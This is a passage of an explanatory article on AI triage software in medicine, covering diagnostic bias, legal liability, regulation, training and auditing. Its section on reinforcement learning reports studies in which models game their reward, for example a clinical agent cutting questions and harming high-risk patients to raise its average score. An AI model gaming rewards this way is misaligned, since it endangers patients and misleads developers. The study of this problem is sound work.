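| Three months after AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. They suggest that the doctors had become less attentive when working without AI guidance.

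The doctors may plausibly have lost skill, but losing so much within three months would be surprising for doctors this experienced. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, or the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it before installation. A change in patients or workload could explain this, and so could a loss of skill that the AI only half made up for. The AI-assisted rate is also close enough to the unaided rates before and after installation that both differences could be due to chance.

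A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Following the same doctors for longer would also help distinguish a loss of skill from a temporary rush, because only the loss of skill should persist or grow while they keep using the AI.

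## Who bears the cost of a missed case

When triage software fails to flag a sick patient and the clinician also misses the illness, the patient suffers most of the harm, in lost health or lost time. A court may later make the clinician, the hospital or the software company compensate the patient for part of it. Some patients are more likely to be missed than others. The legal rules that decide who pays also affect how clinicians respond to later flags.

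### One added detail in a patient's record

In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested whether a remark in the record can move a patient down the queue. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team used emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to pair patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models had to choose which patient in each pair to prioritise, and with neutral information their accuracy was well above chance.

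The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate, and asked again. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, gives the results of 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail:

| Detail | Effect on the models' choices |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Moved away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
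| History of psychiatric emergencies | Moved away in up to 9.5% |
| Stigmatising instead of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

The first two figures are the worst results, and they count only changes that hurt the sicker patient. But the frequent-visitor label did some harm with every model at both hospitals. Nurses and doctors make the same mistake with people they call "frequent flyers".

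At least one pair of wordings in the comparison differed in medical facts as well as tone. The neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", while its stigmatising counterpart described active heroin injection, with the last use that day. Someone who injected heroin today is at higher risk of an overdose or a bloodstream infection, so a model that lowers such a patient's priority is making a worse mistake than reacting to an unkind tone. A better test of wording would compare a note that a man "still has" severe pain with one that he "insists" he does.

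The finding on race seems to conflict with an earlier test at Mount Sinai. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* reports that the models sometimes changed a patient's triage priority even though the clinical details were identical. The two teams used different models and measured different things. A changed answer shows that the patient's background affected the model, but not which answer was right. Jarrett's team knew who had deteriorated, so they could count the changes that would have done harm. However, they only asked the models to choose within a pair, which could hide a small shift in urgency that would matter in a full waiting room.

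### The same symptoms in a woman and a man

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) ran a counterfactual test on five language models, changing only the patient's sex and comparing the Emergency Severity Index levels they assigned. It allowed for 5% of answers to change through random variation, and all five models exceeded that. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the level in 12.0% of cases and rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash changed the level almost as often, with a smaller difference in the same direction, and another model showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. A hospital therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

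Gemini-3-Flash also assigned level 2 to 78% of the level 1 patients, who need immediate lifesaving intervention. That error is far more common than any difference between the sexes, and a counterfactual test would miss it if it affected women and men equally.

The largest sex difference comes from a single set of symptoms. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea, and varied only age and sex. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency department.

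| | Young woman | Man of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that is not caused by a tumour and mostly affects women of childbearing age. They then recommended an ordinary doctor's appointment. For men, they kept a tumour or other mass as a possible diagnosis. This difference disappeared at age 65.

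The models were right that this condition is more common in young women, but they wrongly let the most likely diagnosis decide the urgency. Suppose the chance of a dangerous mass is 3% in the woman and 6% in the man, and anyone above 1% should go to the emergency department. Then both should go, although his risk is twice hers. Wong concludes that triage software must separate urgency from how common each diagnosis is, but this goes too far because the software needs base rates to estimate those risks. The software should compare the probability of the dangerous condition with a suitably low threshold, whatever the most likely diagnosis is. The test repeats one case many times, so the size of the difference may not hold for other symptoms.

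### How one threshold gives two miss rates

Imaging systems were known to miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others before language models came into use. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained classifiers on large collections of chest X-rays and found that they wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In rule-out triage, such an error would mean that no radiologist opens the X-ray.

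Such differences can arise even when the software treats equal scores equally and every score is accurate. In an invented example, the threshold is 10%, and two groups have the same prevalence:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 200, each with a 40% risk | 100, each with a 55% risk |
| Unflagged | 800, each with a 2.5% risk | 900, each with a 5% risk |
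| Diseased and flagged | 80 | 55 |
| Diseased and unflagged | 20 | 45 |
| Share of diseased patients missed | 20% | 45% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the software is worse at telling sick from healthy in group B. Perhaps the disease looks less typical there, or the records contain less information. The software can't distinguish the 45 missed patients from the 855 healthy people who also scored 5%.

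A hospital could lower the threshold for group B to 5%. It would then flag everyone in the group, and one in 20 of the additional flags would be correct. But a patient from group A with the same 5% risk would stay unflagged. The threshold formula based on the harm of each error justifies this difference only if a miss does more harm in group B. Better measurements for group B would reduce its misses without treating patients with the same risk differently.

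The case for a correction is much stronger if the scores are wrong. Suppose doctors have often overlooked the disease in group B and the software was trained on their records. It might give a 5% score to patients whose real risk is 12%. Those patients belong above the 10% threshold, and correcting their scores would apply the same standard to both groups. A hospital that knows only the two miss rates can't tell which problem it has. It also needs to know how many patients at each score were ill, from a source other than the training records, which may leave out the cases doctors overlooked.

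### Jurors and the flag that a radiologist dismissed

A clinician who misses a disease may have to answer for it in court. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether the care was reasonable. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, and his colleagues tested how an AI output affects that judgement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest that led to a death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in what they said about AI. These are the published figures for the brain bleed:

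| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

Rejecting a correct AI flag clearly made the radiologist harder to defend. The defence may have been slightly easier when the AI also missed the bleed, but the difference was about 6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

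The error rate that helped the radiologist was the false omission rate, the share of unflagged cases that have the disease. Bernstein explains this by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic, and judge radiologists less harshly once they learn that it makes mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a false omission rate is usually tiny when disease is rare, as with the 5 diseased scans among 860 unflagged ones in the earlier example. Jurors who hear that the software hardly ever misses a bleed could reasonably infer that this one was very hard to see.

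When a radiologist has rejected a flag, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are false. In the same example it was two in three, and at a prevalence of 1% it was eleven in twelve. Bernstein told AJMC that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with it. A hospital that never measures its own share of false flags would not have this figure to show a jury.

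### Reading once or twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by Bernstein's group, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which makes a bleed worse, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

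In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, and in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after the single reading and in 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is not small, but its exact size is uncertain. The double-reading result was close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who did not use AI.

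The radiologist who read twice also read first without AI, so the study can't show which of the two impressed the jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges this limitation. Jurors seem to reward this way of reading more than its medical benefit justifies, because recording an opinion first did little to stop wrong advice from misleading radiologists in Pesapane's experiment. Bernstein told AJMC that each practice must weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk.

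Few people who make mistakes at work face a jury, and many lawsuits are settled. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University and one of the researchers, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that results from these experiments can help a hospital decide whether to buy a product, which workflow to impose and whether to settle.

### Experts judge refusal harshly too

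Jurors may know too little medicine to understand why a doctor would reject an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond juries by comparing the United States with Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. It used the scenario from an earlier study of US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer is harmed after a doctor either accepts or rejects the chemotherapy dose an AI recommends, which is either standard or unusual.

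Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the averages when the AI recommended the standard dose:

| | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated rejection as less reasonable, but still above the middle of the scale. So medical training doesn't seem to remove the penalty, although these physicians were not experienced court experts.

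When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting the advice and rejecting it got similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings statistically equivalent, but the evidence for this is weak for the German physicians. The 90% confidence interval for that group includes a difference of up to 0.67 points in favor of accepting the advice, almost as large as the 0.72-point gap for the standard dose.

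The study covers only one case, and choosing a chemotherapy dose differs from responding to a triage flag. But looking carefully at a scan that may show a bleed is standard care, so a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag most resembles the doctor who rejected the standard dose.

### A legal reason to follow the software

The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much the mock-jury results should change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose a radiologist cares only about avoiding lawsuits and considers a missed bleed 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Without AI, that radiologist should report a possible bleed whenever its probability exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%.

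If the AI flagged the scan, a jury is about a third more likely to side with the patient after a miss. That makes a miss about 26 times as bad as a false alarm and lowers the threshold for reporting disease to a little under 4%. If the AI flagged nothing, the jury is slightly less likely to side with the patient, and the threshold rises to a little over 5%. Clinicians therefore have a legal incentive to agree with the software, by reporting disease more readily on flagged scans and less readily on unflagged ones.

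These changes are small, and they affect only doubtful cases. Fear of a lawsuit could have a larger effect than the arithmetic suggests, because radiologists don't calculate their risk this way and a rejected flag leaves a record that a lawyer can find. That fear would explain the additional false positives among the Alabama radiologists who used a haemorrhage program, but so would automation bias. No experiment described here has measured whether radiologists change their readings after learning how jurors respond. The mock trials also leave out lawsuits by patients harmed when a radiologist followed a false flag. If juries punished that error just as severely, radiologists would have less incentive to accept doubtful flags.

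### What the FDA assumes about unflagged images

US regulation leaves most of the responsibility for unflagged images with the radiologist. The FDA approved the first "radiological computer aided triage and notification software" in February 2018 and added the category to its rules two years later (FDA, 2020). Under the definition (reproduced by Innolitics), the device runs alongside normal care, which remains "the default option for all cases".

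This assumes that a patient whose scan is unflagged gets the same care as they would without the software. In principle, the definition ensures this by excluding programs that remove cases from the queue. In practice, unflagged patients may wait longer because flagged scans are read first, and the radiologist may be more likely to miss their disease, as happened with the unmarked cancers in the eye-tracking experiment.

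The rules require makers to test their products. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* lists evidence of diagnostic accuracy and of "triage effectiveness", such as a shorter time to review prioritised images. A maker can show that shorter time without measuring how long unflagged patients wait. Makers must also break down their results by factors that could distort them. The examples given include lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment, but not race, sex or income.

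In October 2025, a petition asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage programs, from review before sale under certain conditions. The agency refused in a letter dated April 1, 2026. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, its reasons included differences in performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Those limits are a concern for triage programs because they depend so much on how radiologists behave once the software is running.

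### The EU AI Act and the new liability rules

The European Union regulates emergency triage more directly. Its AI Act of 2024 lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the high-risk uses of AI. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. AI can also count as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. A program that sorts brain scans could therefore be high-risk even if it never sorts patients on arrival.

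Article 14 of the Act also names automation bias, and requires makers to enable a system's overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much and to disregard or override its output. It has no matching requirement about the tendency to ignore correct output. The Act therefore explicitly lets clinicians in Europe override the software, but the German participants in Tacconelli's study judged a doctor who did so less favourably. The experiments on experienced readers show that overseers who know about automation bias can still succumb to it, so a warning in the manual would be a weak way to meet the Article 14 requirement.

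None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not compensate injured patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, covers compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Judges can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of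 harm. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

A program that misses a stroke isn't automatically defective. A program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one diseased patient in ten even when it works as the maker described. The patient would have to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for example because it performed much worse on the hospital's scanner than the maker had stated. A much higher miss rate in one group of patients could also support such a claim, but how courts will treat it is unsettled.

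The directive is more helpful to patients when software and clinician both fail. If a defective program doesn't flag a scan that shows a bleed and a careless radiologist then misses it, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. It can later try to recover part of the money from the radiologist or the hospital. This is a considerable change from 2020, when *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found courts in the UK and Ireland reluctant to hold developers liable.

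### Who should pay

Traditionally, the clinician is held responsible for a missed case, because the clinician makes the final decision and can correct the software. This gives clinicians a reason to check the software's output, and it suits systems that propose something for them to judge. It suits triage poorly, because a radiologist can't correct a result on an image that rule-out triage never showed to anyone. Even when radiologists read every image, those who fear liability for every miss have to read the unflagged scans as slowly as before, which removes most of the time saved.

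Others would make the software company pay. It knows the most about how the program fails, and it can spread the cost of rare injuries over all its customers. But a company that pays for missed cancers and not for radiologists' time has an incentive to set the threshold too low, and the hospital would then pay for the extra readings. The company also doesn't control how many radiologists are on duty.

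A third position puts liability on the hospital. The hospital chooses the product, the staffing and how results appear on the worklist, and it often sets the threshold. It also pays for additional readings, so it is the only one of the three that would pay for both missed cases and false alarms. For triage, this seems the best starting point, provided the hospital can recover money from the maker when the product was defective. However, a small hospital may lack the data and specialists to check the software it buys, and might therefore avoid useful products.

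Under a no-fault scheme, patients get compensation without proving that anyone was careless. New Zealand has one for injuries from medical treatment, and Sweden's patient insurance covers injuries that better care would have avoided. A rule-out programme might fund such a scheme from the readings it saves. In AITIC, the Spanish screening trial, leaving the low-risk mammograms unread would have saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers that standard reading found, or about 3,600 readings saved for each missed cancer. If the programme put aside 5 euros for every reading saved, it would have about 18,000 euros for each of these women. That may be far too little for someone whose cancer has spread. A levy that rises with a product's miss rate would also keep some pressure on its maker, unlike a flat contribution.

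Worklist prioritisation can harm patients in a way that none of these positions handles well. A patient with a bleed that no program looks for may wait longer because the software has moved other people's scans ahead. The software worked as designed, the hospital chose it sensibly and the radiologist read the scan correctly when it came up. Even a no-fault scheme would usually require evidence that the delay caused the injury, which few patients could provide when the wait was only slightly longer.

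## Training a triage system and auditing what it sets aside

Patients can claim compensation for a missed illness only if someone discovers the miss. Under rule-out triage, a miss stays hidden until the patient falls ill, and even then nobody may connect the illness with the software. How developers train the system and where the hospital sets the threshold largely determine how many patients the system misses. Whether anyone finds out depends on how the hospital audits the cases the system sets aside.

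### Choosing the label

A triage system learns from past cases, each with a label that the developers treat as the right answer. In emergency care, the label can be the urgency level a nurse recorded, a later outcome such as admission to intensive care, or the judgment of experts who review the record.

Recorded triage levels are the easiest training labels to get, since nearly every visit has one. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a Kaiser Permanente audit that compared 5.3 million recorded levels with the care each visit needed. The level was too urgent in 28.9% of cases and not urgent enough in 3.3%. Only about two-thirds of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention were assigned the most urgent level on arrival, and Black patients were under-triaged about 19% more often than white patients. A model that copied these levels perfectly would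 repeat all of these mistakes and still score 100% when tested against the same levels.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) accepts that the triage level a nurse assigns is an imperfect standard and aims only to reproduce routine decisions. That aim is reasonable for a tool meant to save nurses time, but not for one meant to catch the patients they miss.

The choice of training records matters too. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, trained eight small models on recorded triage levels from 2,083 US emergency visits. One of them, Qwen3-4B, matched the nurse's level in 48% of cases before training and 66% after. But only 12 patients were at level 4 and none at level 5, so the records included almost nobody who could safely wait. The records also excluded patients who had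 died, some of whom may have been the most instructive cases of under-triage.

Later outcomes don't depend on the nurse's opinion, but they do depend on treatment, as the example of the two patients with equally severe asthma showed. Counting lifesaving treatment as an outcome helps, because a patient whom doctors rescued in the first ten minutes still counts as critically ill. It doesn't help when a patient got no such treatment because nobody recognised the illness.

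Imaging has a similar problem when developers take labels from radiology reports. A report may omit a fracture because the radiologist overlooked it or thought it unimportant, and a network trained on that report learns to treat the fracture as normal. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used reports as its standard but also checked 11 X-rays against CT scans because the AI had flagged fractures that the reports did not mention.

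Expert review can correct both kinds of label, but it is slow, and experts disagree, as they did over the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test. Reviewers who know how a case ended also tend to think the danger was obvious. The sensible compromise is to train on the plentiful labels and have experts review the test set and the cases where the labels conflict, such as patients recorded at level 4 who were in intensive care by the next morning.

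### Penalising missed cases in training

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An ordinary loss treats under-triage and over-triage alike. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty equal to the number of levels between the answer and the correct level, multiplied by *λ*_under if the answer is not urgent enough and by *λ*_over if it is too urgent. It averages this penalty over all the levels, weighting each by the probability that the model gives it.

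Suppose a patient's true level is 2 and the model assigns 60% to level 2, 30% to level 3 and 10% to level 1. If *λ*_under is 3 and *λ*_over is 1, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. Moving ten percentage points from level 3 to level 1 would reduce it to 0.8, so training shifts the probability on the wrong levels towards the more urgent side.

Qiang and colleagues tried four ratios of *λ*_under to *λ*_over on a dataset of 418,100 emergency visits. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the number of additional patients over-triaged for each under-triage avoided, compared with the row above.

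| Penalty ratio | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Price of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | – |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 2.1 |

They recommend a ratio of 3 as a practical compromise. But a department that considers under-triage five times as bad as over-triage should take the last step, accepting 2.1 more over-triages for each under-triage avoided, even though overall accuracy falls slightly.

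A more serious problem is that a case counts as "under-triaged" here when the model rates it less urgent than the recorded level. If these records err in the same direction as Kaiser's, many recorded levels were too urgent. Some of the model's apparent under-triage would then correct those errors, and a heavier penalty would train it to stop correcting them.

Weighting also changes what a score means. In a yes-or-no classifier, if the usual training loss counts each diseased case *w* times, the model's odds end up *w* times the true odds. With a weight of 9, a patient whose true risk is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) gets a score of 50% (even odds). If a hospital then uses the threshold formula based on the harm of each error and chooses 10%, it counts the harm twice and flags everyone with a true risk above about 1.2%. Developers can account for the harms in the training or in the threshold, but if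 they do both, they have to convert the scores back into probabilities before applying the threshold.

### Setting the threshold on local cases

Changing a threshold is much easier than retraining a model, and it lets two hospitals use the same product with different priorities. Those priorities can differ widely. For Nigerian health centres, Gabriel and Olawuyi assign a penalty of 50 points for keeping an emergency patient at the centre when hospitals have room, and 8 points for sending a mild case to hospital at once when hospitals are nearly full.

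A language model's answers imply a threshold for recommending emergency care, even though no threshold is visible. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes and asked each model separately how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. If a model recommends the emergency department whenever its estimate is above 9%, it behaves as though a missed emergency were about ten times as bad as a needless visit. These implied ratios varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that doesn't specify how to weigh the two errors gets whatever ratio its model happens to have.

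Stating a ratio in the prompt usually shifted the recommendations in the right direction. Claude Fable 5's recommendations shifted less than the ratio implied, and GPT-5-mini's hardly shifted when it ran with minimal reasoning. A hospital can instead ask the model only for the probability and apply its own threshold. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing that threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. For each possible threshold, the hospital multiplies the number of missed emergencies by the chosen ratio and adds the number of needless referrals. It then picks the threshold with the lowest total. This works even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, as most were, as long as the model ranks patients well.

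The models did rank the emergencies well, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.99. But the 64 emergencies used to calculate these figures are variants of four vignettes about two illnesses. On a broader set that counted borderline cases as emergencies, the areas were 0.88 to 0.94.

Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to its implied priorities, but their results suggest that inconsistency also contributed. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, to weight missed emergencies five or ten times as heavily, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Changing the threshold alone would normally have produced more false alarms.

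The precision of a local threshold depends on the number of diseased cases in the sample. If the software catches all 20 diseased cases in a hospital's sample, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. In breast screening, where 7 in 1,000 examinations show cancer, collecting 20 cancer cases takes about 2,900 examinations.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the score ignores who will read the case next. In learning to defer, developers train a second model, the router, to choose a reader for each case by comparing how well each one has done on similar cases. The router's objective is to minimise the average, over all cases, of

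*L*(*a_r*, *y*) + *c_r*.

Here *r* is the reader the router chooses, *a_r* is that reader's answer and *y* is the truth. *L* is the harm from the answer, which is C_FN for a miss, C_FP for a false alarm and zero for a correct answer. The second term, *c_r*, is the cost of the reader's time, which is close to zero for the AI alone. The total jumps whenever the router switches readers, so training uses a smooth substitute.

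*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of human review and the human's error rate. A hypothetical example shows how they interact. Missing a cancer is as bad as 100 needless readings, and a radiologist who opens the case misses 20% of cancers. Releasing a case with cancer risk *p* unread has an expected loss of 100*p*. Deferring it has an expected loss of 1 + 20*p*, ignoring the radiologist's false alarms. Deferral is therefore better when *p* is above 1.25%. If the radiologist misses half of the cancers, this threshold rises to 2%.

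The router sends fewer cases to radiologists who read badly. The calculation is correct, but the policy may be poor, because those radiologists may be reading badly only because they are tired or because a low score has reassured them. The router is also trained on readings that clinicians made before it existed, and its deferrals may change how they read. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians left more patients untreated after a deferral than they had without AI.

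*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on the 324 chest X-rays from Agarwal's experiment, using real radiologists' readings. The study pooled the radiologists into one average reader and added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
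| Radiologist with AI | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between AI and radiologist | 92.0% |
| Router with all three options | 97.5% |

The last router sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. The size of its gain is hard to explain, because a version whose only input was which of 14 findings it was deciding about, without the X-ray or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. Such a router can only assign each finding to whichever reader is best at it, so adding a third reader helps only on findings where that reader beats both of the others. In two simulated comparisons that Sun and colleagues built to resemble these data, the radiologist with AI usually scored between the other two. The result needs replication before a hospital relies on it, and the accuracy measure counts a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm as equal errors.

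CRS-Triage uses a simpler rule and defers whenever the model's confidence is low. With a fifth of patients deferred, 4.7% of the rest were under-triaged, compared with 9.6% when the model triaged everyone. About 60% of the under-triage errors were therefore among the deferred fifth. But these data can't show whether a nurse would correct those errors, because the level a nurse recorded is used as the correct answer.

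### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward penalises under-triage *K* times as heavily as over-triage, a large enough *K* makes it worthwhile to send everyone to the emergency department. With prevalence *π*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, escalating everyone earns more than the model's own judgement when

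*K* > (1 − *π*) × *Sp* / [*π* × (1 − *Se*)].

For a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, in a population where one patient in ten is an emergency, the penalty *K* would have to exceed 72 before escalating everyone scored better than using the model's judgments. But developers often add emergencies to the training set so that the model has enough examples to learn from. If half the training cases are emergencies, the threshold falls to 8. A penalty that would be moderate in a real department can then teach the model to escalate everyone.

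Scoring rules that don't penalize over-triage carry the same risk. Zhang and colleagues also report a "range accuracy", which accepts answers one level too urgent but none that are too low, and requires level 1 to be exact. In their 2,083 cases, a program that answered "level 2" for every patient would score 91%, even though it would not sort patients at all and would rate all 171 level 1 patients one level too low.

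In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite triage programs, keeping those that scored best on a mixture of accuracy and sensitivity to emergencies. On the 45 vignettes that guided the search, sensitivity rose from 60% to 97% and accuracy from 77% to 87%. On vignettes from another source, the best program still caught every emergency, but its accuracy was only 75% because it over-triaged milder cases. This fairer test shows moderate over-escalation, well short of escalating everyone. Off-the-shelf models make the same trade-off. In *AcuityBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least under-triage but relatively high over-triage, while GPT-5-mini had the least over-triage but under-triaged more.

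A reward can also train a model to reach answers carelessly. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on simulated patients. The model could ask questions before choosing an action, and its reward was the value of the action minus 0.03 for each question. In a prescription-renewal task, it learned first from examples of careful questioning and then from the reward.

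| | Average reward, all 60 patients | Average reward, 7 high-risk patients | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

The average reward improved while the high-risk patients did much worse. Their loss of 0.163 lowers the average over all 60 patients by only 0.019, less than half of the 0.045 the model gains by asking 1.5 fewer questions. With only 7 high-risk patients, the exact figures are unreliable, but the same arithmetic would apply in a larger test as long as high-risk patients are rare and the reward is an average.

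Murphy and Saenz also tried giving the model a bonus for each question, based on how much it reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. With this bonus, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible reward for 67% of moderate-risk patients in a diagnostic task, up from 38%. The bonus barely improved results for high-risk patients in the prescription task. In a third task, too large a bonus made the model ask more questions than it needed. When the researchers removed every high-risk case from the initial examples for the diagnostic task, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reward. Developers should therefore check, before training starts, that the model sometimes chooses the emergency action and that always choosing it would not earn the highest reward.

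### Why a system looks better when nobody checks

Once a system is running, hospitals usually learn the truth about flagged cases because a clinician examines them, but they learn much less about unflagged ones. Statisticians call the resulting distortion in estimates of the system's accuracy partial verification bias.

In the hypothetical programme of 10,000 screening examinations used earlier, the system at its higher threshold flags 63 cancers and leaves 7 among the 6,958 unflagged examinations. If nobody reads the unflagged examinations, the only known cancers are the 63 that the system flagged. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 100%, and would be the same if it had missed 40 cancers instead of 7.

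Pooling a small sample of unflagged cases with all the flagged ones gives a misleading picture of the system's accuracy. Suppose radiologists read 348 of the unflagged examinations, or 5%, and find one cancer. Among the checked cases, the system flagged 63 of 64 cancers, or 98%. Its specificity appears to be about 10% instead of 70%, because the checked cases include all of the false positives but only a twentieth of the correctly unflagged examinations.

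The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, scales the sample back up to the group it came from. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* sets out the calculation, which for this design amounts to

estimated misses = diseased cases in the sample × unflagged cases / sample size.

One cancer in a sample of 348 from the 6,958 examinations set aside gives an estimate of 1 × 6,958 / 348, or about 20 missed cancers. With 63 cancers detected, the estimated sensitivity is 63 / (63 + 20), or 76%. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested corrections of this kind in 162 simulated scenarios where reviewers checked every flagged patient and a sample of the rest. Ignoring the sampling caused substantial bias, and correcting for it removed that bias.

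The correction assumes that, among unflagged cases with the same recorded characteristics, those with disease are as likely to be checked as those without. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains this condition, treating the unchecked cases as missing data. A random sample meets the condition, but a sample of women who came back with a lump doesn't, because they have cancer far more often than the other women whose examinations weren't flagged. Applying their cancer rate to all unflagged examinations would make the system look much worse than it is.

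### What a 5% sample shows

An unbiased estimate can still be almost useless. If the 348 examinations are a random sample, each of the 7 missed cancers has a 5% chance of being in it, with these results:

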